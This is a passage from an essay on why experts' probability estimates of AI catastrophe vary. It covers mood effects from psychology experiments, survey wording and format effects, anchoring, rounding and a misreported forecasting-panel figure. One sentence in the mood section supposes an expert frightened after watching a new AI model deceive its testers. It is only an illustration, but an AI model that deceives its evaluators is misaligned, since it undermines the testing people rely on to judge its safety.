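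All of this is unproven for AI catastrophe. The experiments on these models asked about weather and elections, which people have plenty of experience with. Huang and colleagues question whether mental simulation could plausibly produce probabilities even in ordinary cases. The patterns in people's answers also don't prove that they are imagining anything, since Zhu and Griffiths found similar biases, and the same peak in variation near 50%, in four language models from 2023.

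Experts may not think about AI this way, however. Someone who writes about AI takeover for a living can picture it easily even if she considers it unlikely, and she may correct for that ease when she answers. Arguments are also harder to count than snowy days, since one good argument can outweigh ten weak ones. And if an expert keeps repeating a number she remembers, the construction view describes only her first answer, while the read-out view describes all the later ones.

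### Estimates of one in a million

Very small estimates are the hardest to explain as a count of imagined futures. In the Bayesian sampler, the lowest possible answer for someone who imagines N futures is b/(N + 2b). With b at 0.27, a person would have to imagine about 270 futures without a catastrophe to answer 0.1%, as several of the sceptics did. To answer one in a million, she would need about 270,000, which would take 75 hours at one per second. Costello and Watts's model has a similar difficulty, since an average answer of one in a million would require her to misread no more than one memory in a million.

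People who give such answers are probably using another method. They may multiply the probabilities of several steps, or decide that the event is practically impossible and then choose how many zeros to write. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater expect people to reason differently about questions they can work out without sampling, such as those about coins and dice. The sceptic whose step-by-step calculation came to about a hundredth of the direct answer seems to have used two methods. The gap could come from an upward bias in the direct answer or from a calculation that left out some routes to catastrophe.

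If people estimate a small probability by choosing how many zeros to put in "one in 1,000...", random variation doesn't have to push their answers upwards. Someone who wavers between one in a hundred thousand and one in ten million is as likely to be too low as too high on the log-odds scale. Her answers could vary enormously without the upward bias that miscounting causes.

The direction of the bias also differs between people. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021), in *Individual differences in the perception of probability*, found that people's estimates in a task were accurate on average, but individuals had substantial biases. Some pulled their estimates towards the middle and others pushed them towards the extremes, and these biases persisted despite extensive practice.

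Lowering every expert's estimate by a standard amount would therefore be a mistake. Even for an expert whose answers drift towards the middle, the correction depends heavily on d. If her answers average 10%, the figure without the bias would be 8.3% if d is 2%, but only 2.4% if d is 8%. Both are estimates of what she would say without the bias, and she could still be wrong about AI.

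## How mood changes probability estimates

If experts judge the risk from AI by imagining possible futures, a low mood may change which futures come to mind. Psychologists have tested similar ideas for more than forty years by putting people in good or bad moods and asking them how likely illnesses, crimes and strokes of luck are. No published study seems to have done this with estimates of AI catastrophe, so any conclusion about AI experts has to be extrapolated from studies of other people judging other events.

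### Moods with and without a connection to AI

An expert who has slept badly or lost a grant may feel gloomy when she answers a survey about AI. Psychologists call this an incidental mood, because its cause is unrelated to the question. If she is afraid because she just watched a new model deceive its testers, her fear is an integral emotion, meaning that the thing she is judging caused it.

A bad night's sleep is not evidence about AI, so if it raises an expert's estimate, the rise is an error. Fear of AI is harder to assess. Slovic and Peters, in *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006), contrast "risk as feelings", instinctive reactions to danger, with "risk as analysis", which relies on logic and scientific deliberation. An expert may feel alarmed by a demonstration before she can explain why. She could be responding to a real danger that her calculations missed, as Carlsmith thinks his gut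 feelings eventually did, or just to a vivid video.

The same fear can be integral to one question and incidental to another. Chambers (2022), in *Replicating the relationship between emotions and judgments of risk*, gives the example of fear of nuclear war affecting judgments of other risks. During a nuclear crisis, an expert's fear would reasonably influence her forecast of nuclear war, but its influence on her forecast of AI catastrophe would mostly be error.

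### How a feeling could change a number

One explanation is that moods bring matching memories to mind. A sad person remembers more sad events and may imagine more sad futures. In the Bayesian sampler with b at 0.27, if an expert pictures six futures and each has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, her average answer will be 13%. If sadness doubles that chance to 20%, her average answer rises to 22%.

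People may also treat a feeling as information. When asked about a risk, they may take unease that came from somewhere else as a sign of danger. In a 1983 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People were more satisfied on sunny days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather. Mood-matched recall can't easily explain this, since mentioning the weather shouldn't change which memories come to mind. The result makes sense if people were using their mood as evidence and stopped once they saw where it came from.

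Slovic and Peters call relying on feelings about a risk the affect heuristic. It tends to lead people who like a new technology to think that its benefits are high and its risks low, and people who dislike it to think the reverse. In reality the two can rise together, as when a more capable AI system is both more useful and more dangerous. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) reports two large replications in which people's judgments of risk and benefit were strongly opposed across three technologies. But telling people that a technology had low benefits did not make them think it riskier, so the heuristic doesn't work equally well in every direction. The link between judgments of risk and benefit also seemed to depend partly on moods unrelated to the technology.

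Unlike these three explanations, which mostly treat all bad feelings alike, appraisal theory distinguishes emotions by the judgment about the situation that each one includes. According to the theory, this judgment carries over to whatever the person thinks about next. Frightened people feel uncertain and powerless, so they see danger elsewhere too. Angry people feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) gives this as part of the reason anger changes how people perceive risk. If the theory is right, fear should raise an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, and anger should lower it.

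A bad mood might also make people think less well. *All Negative Moods are Not equal* lists this as a separate effect, alongside darker thoughts and attempts to cheer oneself up. It would matter even if the mood didn't affect which futures the expert imagined. In the sampler, someone too distracted to picture many futures gives answers that vary more and lie closer to 50%. Low estimates would therefore rise, including those of an expert who was cheerful but very tired.

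### The original experiments

Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, credit Johnson and Tversky (1983) with the seminal work on incidental mood and risk. Johnson and Tversky had people read short newspaper-style stories and then estimate how often various misfortunes occur. People who read about a tragic death gave higher estimates for a wide range of risks. The similarity between the story and the risk made no difference, which surprised the researchers. If the stories had worked by bringing particular dangers to mind, a story about a death from disease should have raised estimates of disease more than estimates of fire. A sad story that involved no deadly danger also raised the estimates, and a happy story lowered them.

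Wright and Bower (1992), in *Mood effects on subjective probability assessment*, put people in a happy or sad mood and asked them directly for the probabilities of good and bad events. Happy people gave higher probabilities for the good events and lower ones for the bad, and sad people did the opposite. A later version of the task asks for a percentage from 0 to 100 for each of seven good events and seven bad ones. Wright and Bower's experiment is the closest of the classic ones to a survey on AI, but its questions concern things like winning the lottery, on which the participants were not experts.

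The effect seems to occur with everyday moods as well as those induced by psychologists. Mayer, Gaschke and colleagues (1992), in *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect*, studied people in whatever mood they were already in. Happier people thought good weather was more likely, for example, and the pattern appeared in three samples of 202, 1,065 and 524 people, the last drawn from across a US state. Because people weren't randomly assigned to moods, though, the results could reflect a cheerful temperament rather than a cheerful mood.

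DeSteno and colleagues (2000) then showed that the effect depends on which bad mood a person is in. In four studies, sadness mainly raised people's probability estimates for sad events, and anger mainly for infuriating ones. The researchers concluded that people were using their emotions as information and that the bias was not inevitable.

Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) is the best-known test of appraisal theory. Three of its four studies, with samples of 75, 601 and 118, compared people who were generally fearful, angry or happy. The fourth induced fear or anger. Fearful people were pessimistic about their chances in life, while angry people were optimistic and gave estimates more like those of happy people. The difference between fear and anger was largest when people found it unclear how certain or controllable an event was.

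An expert's anger at AI companies for cutting corners could raise or lower their estimate of catastrophe. In DeSteno's studies, anger made people think infuriating events were more likely, and a catastrophe caused by corporate recklessness would be such an event. In Lerner and Keltner's, anger made people more optimistic about risk in general. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger for AI.

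### Americans after September 11

The largest of the early experiments took place two months after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Lerner and colleagues questioned a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans, aged 13 to 88, for *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). They asked some participants to dwell on what frightened them about the attacks and others on what angered them. Fear raised their estimates of risk and anger lowered them. People who were already more afraid or more angry showed the same pattern. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60–80% of that gap. Angry people also supported tougher policies, according to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003).

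The same survey shows that relevant information and emotion can affect estimates differently. Respondents estimated the probability, over the next 12 months, of five events related to terrorism and three routine risks, such as being a victim of other violent crime. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) found that people's estimates of terrorism depended on whether they lived within 100 miles of the site, but their estimates of routine risks did not. That is sensible, because living near a target affects the danger of terrorism and not much else. Fear and anger about the attacks affected both kinds of estimate, including the chance of catching flu, which had nothing to do with the attacks.

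On average, participants put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). Lerner called this an "overwhelming overestimation of risk". Fear does not explain all of it, because people often overestimate very small probabilities even when judging the weather. Only the comparison between people randomly assigned to dwell on fear or anger isolates the effect of emotion.

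Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) followed the sample until late 2002 in *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*. People's estimates had changed in line with their experiences over the year, but they did not recognise the change. Inducing fear also raised their judgments of how large the risk had been in the past. If AI experts are similar, a frightened expert who says she has "always thought it was about 20%" may sincerely misremember a year in which she said 10%, and only a dated record of her answers would reveal the error.

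### Which effects held up

The most careful recent test is a registered report, a study whose plan a journal or review body approves before anyone collects the data. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's studies with 780 Americans recruited online. The original results were worth checking because some of the p-values, at 0.055 and 0.08, were just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The tests were also one-tailed, according to a footnote, meaning they could detect an effect in only one direction. Researchers had cited the original paper almost 5,000 times, but none had published a direct replication.

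Participants filled in questionnaires about how fearful, angry and happy they generally were. They then rated their chances of experiencing 23 events, compared with other people of the same age and gender. The table shows how each trait correlated with optimism, which for a bad event means thinking it less likely.

| Trait | All events | Good events | Bad events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.36 |
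| Anger | −0.15 | 0.06 | −0.28 |
| Happiness | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

People prone to anger were also more fearful and less happy. Once Lu and colleagues adjusted for this, anger was associated with optimism overall, as appraisal theory predicts, but the optimism was about good events, such as winning an award. Anger-prone people were still more pessimistic about bad events, as were fearful people. AI catastrophe is a bad event, so this result doesn't support the idea that anger would lower an expert's estimate.

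The theory's predictions held up better for ambiguous events, where anger was associated with optimism and fear with pessimism. But when participants rated how certain and controllable the events were, six of the seven events classed as ambiguous from their ratings were good ones, and the seventh was divorce. The apparent effect of ambiguity may therefore largely be another effect of the events being good. Chambers (2024), in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, endorsed the replication after a review in which one referee called it partially successful.

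The replication provides little evidence about passing moods, because it measured only temperament and did not repeat the study that induced emotions. It also does not show that the pessimists were wrong. Someone with a bad temper may really be more likely to get divorced or be sued, and an anxious person may know that her health is poor. No expert has this kind of private knowledge about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

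*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020), a meta-analysis of 68 samples with 9,544 participants, is the best summary of research on induced fear. More fearful people took fewer risks and thought risks were greater, with an average correlation of 0.22. Results varied widely between studies, and most of the variation remains unexplained. They were somewhat more consistent for estimates of likelihood than for gambling decisions.

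Some studies compared frightened people with angry people, while others compared them with people in a neutral mood. If anger makes risks look smaller, the comparison with angry people should show the bigger difference. Wake and colleagues found the reverse. The average correlation was 0.13 across 15 results with an angry comparison group and 0.25 across 44 with a neutral one. These averages combine gambles with probability estimates, and 15 results are not many. Still, they fit better with the older view that bad moods in general make people more wary.

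*The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022) gives more support to appraisal theory. It combines 28 experiments and finds that effects differ between emotions, partly as the theory predicts. But these results are weak evidence about probability estimates because they concern decisions, and a frightened person can turn down a gamble without thinking she is any more likely to lose.

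Other findings on emotion and risk have failed to replicate. A famous experiment suggested that people prefer emotionally attractive prizes, such as a kiss from a film star, when winning them is uncertain. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* records that a large international replication found a tiny effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08). Far more evidence supports the general link between fear and higher risk estimates, but this failure is a reason not to rely heavily on any single classic experiment.

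### How large the effect might be

An anxious temperament can help explain why one expert's estimates consistently differ from other experts', but not why her estimate rises from 10% in March to 20% in June, because her temperament is the same in both months. Experiments that induce fear are the relevant ones for changes in one person's estimate.

In the 28 samples where Wake and colleagues could measure it, the correlation between fear and wariness of risk averaged 0.16. With equal numbers of frightened and calm people, this means the frightened group would be more wary by about a third of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen frightened person would be more wary than a randomly chosen calm person 59% of the time, compared with 50% if fear had no effect.

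We can roughly estimate the effect on AI forecasts by assuming that induced fear moves experts' answers by the same fraction of the spread between them. In the like-minded group imagined earlier, whose log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.06, fear would add about 0.34 to an expert's log-odds, raising an estimate of 10% to 13.5%. In a group with a standard deviation of 1.5, it would add 0.48, raising the same estimate to about 15%. The true effect could easily be smaller, since experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published, and experts may have firmer views than the people in these experiments.

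Suppose unrelated worries put an expert in this state one day in four. Her changes of mood would then add variation with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.21 in log-odds. If her answers varied with a standard deviation of 0.42, like those of the software consultants who estimated the same task twice, mood would account for between an eighth and a quarter of the variance. If the standard deviation were 0.8, as in the experiments on students, mood would account for 3–7%. On these assumptions, most of the unexplained movement in an expert's estimate would come from something other than fear.

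Long moods are harder to detect than short ones. Someone who is depressed from November to March may give identical estimates two weeks apart that winter, even if both are too high. Hepburn, Barnhofer and Williams point out in *The future is bright?* that most people expect the future to bring more good than bad, whereas many patients with mood disorders do not. This doesn't tell us which group is better at forecasting AI. Cheerfulness may push estimates too low just as gloom may push them too high, so an expert who says 2% in an excellent mood deserves as much suspicion as one who says 30% in a terrible mood.

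### Professionals, incentives and awareness

One study of financial professionals suggests that professionals, a group that includes AI experts, can let their moods affect their work. In *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, Cohn and colleagues (2015) had financial professionals think about either a booming or a crashing stock market. Those who thought about a crash were more afraid and took less risk with their own money. Alempaki and co-authors looked for similar effects in a more varied population, in a series of experiments with more than 1,900 participants. They found that thinking about good or bad experiences had no systematic effect on people's willingness to take risks. They also doubted that fear was the explanation, although people who felt better in general did take more risks.

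DeHaan, Madsen and Piotroski (2017), in *Do Weather-Induced Moods Affect the Processing of Earnings News?*, compared stock analysts who followed the same company but were in different weather. Analysts in unpleasant weather were slower or less likely to respond to the company's results. This suggests that bad weather makes analysts less active, which is different from making them more pessimistic. An AI expert in the same state might be more likely to leave her old estimate unchanged, which would make her estimates look more stable.

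In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) found that juvenile court judges in a US state between 1996 and 2012 gave longer sentences in the week after a prominent college football team unexpectedly lost. The effect came from judges who had graduated from that college. This makes mood a plausible explanation, because a loss should matter most to the team's supporters. However, unexpected wins made no difference, which would be surprising if good and bad moods had opposite effects.

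Other results of this kind have not held up when checked. Heyes and Saberian (2019) reported that US immigration judges granted asylum less often on hot days. Holger Spamann, a law professor, then found coding and data errors in the analysis. Correcting them cut the estimated effect by two-thirds and left it indistinguishable from zero. In a larger sample covering 1990 to 2019, the estimated effect had the opposite sign. Researchers who study the effects of weather or sports results can choose among many teams, temperatures and types of decision, so some striking results will appear by chance. Even the reliable studies don't measure mood directly, and those on sentencing measure choices about punishment rather than probability estimates.

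Offering people money doesn't seem to reduce the effect of mood. Wake and colleagues found larger effects of fear when people were playing for real rewards, with an average correlation of 0.30 compared with 0.16 without them. The 2022 meta-analysis of incidental emotions found that financial consequences made no difference. Either way, organisers of an AI survey would gain little by paying for accuracy, since they can't pay anyone after a catastrophe.

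Knowing the cause of a mood looks like a more promising way to limit its effect. Besides Schwarz and Clore's experiment, Masters and colleagues cite two later studies in which naming a feeling weakened its effect. For this reason, they waited until after the main task to ask participants how the experiment's video clips had made them feel. Procedures for eliciting estimates could use this effect deliberately, but it works only if the person can identify the cause. An expert knows when it is raining but may not know whether she feels uneasy because of AI, her health or her job.

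The experiment by Masters and colleagues also suggests that mood matters more when the odds are unknown, as they are for AI catastrophe. Participants watched a documentary about a coral reef, a frightening scene from *The Shining*, or news reports from the 1990s about the deadly human disease linked to infected beef. They then put a price on two lotteries with a prize of £12, one with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance. The news reports changed valuations more than the horror film did, and the effects were stronger for the lottery with unknown odds. But the effects appeared only in men, and fear doesn't seem to explain them. Among people who saw the horror film, reported fear was not linked to how they valued either lottery, although a different emotional response, which the film was not meant to produce, did seem to play a part. For the news reports, the researchers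 found no reliable link between reported emotions and valuations.

### Mood and estimates of AI catastrophe

No published study appears to have recorded AI experts' moods alongside repeated estimates of catastrophe. Participants in the adversarial collaboration did not name mood as a main reason for changing their estimates. That is weak evidence that mood had no effect, because participants in Schwarz and Clore's experiment didn't notice the weather's influence until someone mentioned it.

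People who worry about AI describe moods that could have several causes. One Londoner, who organised an event on AI policy in 2023, has written about waking up most mornings that February with a vague sense of doom. Possible causes included rapid progress at OpenAI, constant reading about AI risk, the dark winter, an anxious temperament and the lack of secure funding for the project that paid the bills. In March a friend asked for a probability of doom, and after some hesitation the Londoner answered about 20%. The account includes no second estimate made in a better mood, so it can't show whether the gloom affected the first.

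The same writer describes a PhD student in machine learning who was miserable in spring 2021, frightened that AI would kill him and lonely because nobody in his laboratory took the danger seriously. A year later he had left the PhD and felt much better, but he still thought that AI would probably kill him. His exact probability estimate may have changed, though, and the writer was describing both conversations from memory.

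A survey might well find that anxious experts give higher estimates, but the correlation alone would not show why. Anxiety could be raising the estimates, or the estimates could be causing the anxiety, since someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing her and her children has good reason to be anxious. It's also possible that neither causes the other, if people with a gloomy temperament expect the worst from AI and feel anxious about most things.

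Repeated surveys would only partly separate the effect of mood from the effect of new evidence. If researchers asked the same experts about their mood every day and their estimates every month, mood might appear to worsen shortly before estimates rose, even if new evidence caused both changes. An alarming new model could frighten an expert the same evening, but the researchers would not record her new estimate until the next monthly survey. The two effects are also hard to separate for the audience at the Harvard event, because a talk about human extinction gives people arguments and frightens them within the same hour.

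To tell whether mood changes experts' estimates or the estimates change their mood, researchers need a mood that AI could not have caused. They could compare the answers of experts whose football team had just won or lost, or randomly assign experts to watch a sad or neutral film before a survey. Comparing two separate groups would take about 300 experts in total to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation. That is more than the 264 people whose answers the Forecasting Research Institute compared over nine months.

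Testing each expert in both moods would take fewer people, because lasting differences between experts would cancel out. If the film moved answers by 0.34 in log-odds, about 24 experts would be enough with occasion noise of 0.42, and about 87 with noise of 0.8. The main obstacle would again be experts' memory of their earlier answers, so the researchers would need a question the experts had never answered.

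## How wording and answer format change the number

Asking experts a question they have never answered would keep them from relying on their memory of earlier answers, but any difference between the new answer and the old one might then come from the change in wording rather than a change of mind. Repeating a question exactly mostly avoids this problem, because the wording biases both answers in much the same way and the bias mostly cancels when they are compared.

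Averaging many people's answers reduces noise, but it doesn't reduce a wording effect, because everyone who reads the question is exposed to it. Suppose a new version of a question adds 0.75 to everyone's log-odds. A typical answer of 5% becomes 10%, and a larger survey only makes the false change look more certain. Consistent answers don't rule out a format effect either. Whitcomb and colleagues found that a person can be reliable with both numbers and odds, but that person can still give higher probabilities in one format than in the other.

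### One in twenty or one in 15 million

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates recruited online. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the institute's research director about what happened next in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

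The institute asked the same group again, in a different format. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Reduction |
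|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Each median fell by more than 13 in log-odds, about two and a half times the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group at the end of the adversarial collaboration.

The institute had changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. One commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* argued that the format was enough to explain the result, because people see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. Another thought the list of very rare events would have the larger effect, and proposed giving one group rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group common examples as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance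 of rolling a five. The order could also have mattered, since everyone answered in percentages first and had time to reconsider.

A later survey suggests that the examples had at least some effect. When the institute removed the rarest ones and asked members of the public again, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger told Rodriguez that these people might be very poor at judging small probabilities, or might be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they meant only that the risk is very low, the number they gave depended on which examples the institute had listed.

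Percentages can be just as misleading. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction. When asked if she meant the chance was zero, she said, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Someone who rarely thinks about probabilities below 1% may use 15% to mean "probably not".

An example can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, closer to the true figure of around one in 50,000. This was one person's guess, and Karger said he didn't know whether examples help on average. Death records provide a right answer for stings, but nobody can check which format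 makes estimates of AI catastrophe more accurate.

### Would experts do the same?

One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The adversarial collaboration gives this some support, since its participants answered in percentages and two of the sceptics still finished at 0.0001%, or one in a million.

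A critic replied that the effect could be much smaller among experts than among the public and still be huge. If the change of format cut superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by 10,000, the employee's statements would all still be true. The critic wondered whether, with a different form, people would now be quoting a median of 1 in 50,000 for AI experts. Even an effect one-tenth as large as the public's, on the log-odds scale, would lower the AI experts' median from 3% to about 0.8%. When Rodriguez interviewed Karger in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters.

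The institute had already planned to study the problem. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people tend to treat a tiny probability as zero until someone asks them to think about it, and then give it too much weight. Asking about a remote risk may therefore raise people's estimates of it. The institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters can judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether their judgments are accurate in simulated worlds where the answer is known. By September 2024, a team led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger warned that the result might not hold in a larger sample.

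### The questions in the surveys of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving each researcher one of three questions about extinction. These are the results from 2023:

| What AI researchers gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
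| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet the median estimate was twice as high for the question about control. Different people answered each version, so individuals didn't necessarily contradict themselves. Naming a specific cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

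The medians also make the difference look larger than it was. Many people answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other when the share answering at least 10% passes one half. That share was 47% for the general question and 51% for the question about control. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large between the shares about one time in ten.

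Almost all the respondents also answered a question in another format. They assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the "extremely bad" outcome an average of 9%, compared with an average of about 17% across the three extinction questions.

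The definitions would suggest the reverse. "Extremely bad" could include disasters other than extinction, and the question assumed very advanced AI, so its average should have been higher. A likely reason it wasn't is that anyone who gave more probability to one of the five outcomes had to take it from another. A question about extinction alone has no such limit. In Huang and colleagues' study, people's separate probabilities for an outcome and its opposite usually added up to more than 100%.

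The choice of question affects whether AI researchers seem to have become less worried. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the average for the general extinction question rose slightly.

Format also had a large effect on forecasts of AI's arrival. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the probability that machines would outperform humans at every task by certain years, and the other half for the years by which that probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The date for a 50% chance was 34 years away for respondents given years and 17 years away for those given probabilities. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift is still meaningful because both surveys used both formats, but comparing one format in 2022 with the other in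 2023 would have been badly misleading.

The format can also affect how consistent people appear. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar's value in roubles. Participants gave either probabilities for fixed ranges or the values that matched fixed probabilities. People's accuracy in one survey correlated with their accuracy in a later one at 0.26 when they gave probabilities and 0.58 when they gave values. But some people found giving values confusing and put them in an impossible order. The method is also hard to apply to catastrophe, because an expert who thinks there is a 3% chance that AI will ever cause one can't name a year by which the chance reaches 5%.

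### Two answers from the same person

In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptic who halved an estimate of 0.2% did so after answering a series of questions based on Carlsmith's argument, which breaks the path to catastrophe into steps. Those answers gave a probability of roughly 0.002%, a hundredth of the direct estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the participant's view that the two sets of questions described the end result differently but had the same intent.

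The participant admitted to "hedging up" in the direct estimate, partly because the future was so uncertain. The participant also disliked forecasting 0% and felt it was wrong to use so many significant digits, reasons unrelated to AI. Even the halved estimate was about 50 times the calculated figure.

Small differences at each step can produce a gap this large. Carlsmith's calculation has six steps. Someone who gives each step 35% ends up with about 0.2%, while someone who gives each step 16% or 17% ends up with about 0.002%. The method can also produce high estimates, since someone with no firm views who answers 60% at every step gets 4.7%, close to Carlsmith's original 5%. A step-by-step estimate is therefore not automatically better than a direct one, although breaking up a question can help when the steps are easier to judge than the whole.

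Participants in the same project also gave very different answers when the outcome was broader. They estimated the chance that, before 2100, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or, through misuse or misalignment, leave people in a typical country rating their lives below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median was 0.12% for existential catastrophe and 7.6% for the broader outcome, while the concerned group's medians were 20% and 35%. Broadening the outcome therefore reduced the gap between the groups from 5.3 to 1.9 in log-odds. One of these sceptics, if asked for an undefined "P(doom)", could answer 0.1% one week and 8% the next without changing their mind.

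### Earlier estimates as anchors

People's answers tend to move towards a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The 2022 tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, and a similar figure from Carlsmith, as the highest estimate they could respectably give.

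The list can't have had the same effect on everyone. According to Karger, the AI experts' private forecasts before any discussion had a median of 6% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters' had a median of 0.5%. The experts' figure is close to 5%, but that may be because some of the listed forecasts came from people who shared their outlook. Karger also saw an expert in the tournament rely on Ord's book and a superforecaster dismiss it as "one random philosopher's beliefs".

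Ord and Carlsmith had studied the subject, so a forecaster who knows less may be right to move towards their estimates. To measure anchoring, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups different lists, or show them numbers that clearly have nothing to do with AI. Even a reasonable response to the list makes the rounds of a repeated survey harder to compare. If the list appears in March but not in June, an expert's estimate may fall simply because she no longer sees those numbers.

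### Round numbers

Most people who say 5% don't mean to rule out 4% or 6%. Rounding to the nearest 5% can hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. An expert whose view rises from 3% to 7% will answer 5% both times, although her log-odds have risen by 0.89. If her view then rises from 7% to 8%, her answer will jump from 5% to 10%, a change of 0.75 in log-odds, which is about five times the actual change in her view.

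Rounding can also hide changes across a whole field. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, but the median was 5% both times.

People may round small probabilities down to zero, and the answer format affects how often they do. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared typed answers with answers marked on a line running from 0% to 100%. People who used the line gave fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, especially if they were less comfortable with numbers. Answers in all the formats correlated with people's health and health behaviour, and the line did slightly better where there was a difference. Some zeros in AI surveys may therefore mean "very unlikely" rather than "impossible". A simple line would not help much with very small probabilities, though, because on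 a 10-centimetre line the mark for 0.1% would be a tenth of a millimetre from the end.

### A forecast of other people's opinions

A survey result can also be reported as the answer to a different question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel's members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario most closely matched the world. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic, noticed the error, another critic, the blogger titotal, then pointed it out, and the institute corrected its wording.

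The two questions have different answers unless an expert expects the whole panel to agree. Suppose she thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, because people will disagree about what counts. Her best forecast of the share is then

**0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%**

By the same reasoning, the published figure reveals little about experts' own views. An expert who forecasts a share of 23% has a credence in rapid progress of only about 5% if she has these expectations about the panel, but 23% if she expects the panel to be unanimous.

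Nobody knows how many panellists answered the question as written. It was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. If the expert in the example misread the question the first time and read it correctly the next, her answer would rise from 23% to 35% although her beliefs had not changed. That is a change of 0.59 in log-odds, larger than the typical participant's change during the adversarial collaboration.

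Karger defended the design, arguing that the institute can check forecasts of the panel's choices in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. He also thought that asking a stubborn expert to predict colleagues' answers was useful because it separates the expert's own view from the panel's. titotal thought a single question can't separate the two, since a forecast of 50% could come from someone who is unsure about AI or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal recommended asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that the institute can score. Both agreed that the error did not undermine the rest of the institute's report.

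Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI is far more capable by the end of 2030, and robots in some modern homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Bouchard put the chance of AI having those capabilities by then at less than 1 in 1,000. Labelling that scenario "slow" may make rapid progress seem more normal to panellists. The institute could test this by showing some panellists the scenarios without the labels, or by adding a scenario in which AI progress almost stops.

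## Averaging estimates and weighing a single one

When every member of a panel answers the same question in the same format, averaging their answers reduces the effect of both the differences between members and the occasion noise in each answer. Averaging repeated answers from the same people reduces only the effect of the occasion noise.

### More answers or more people

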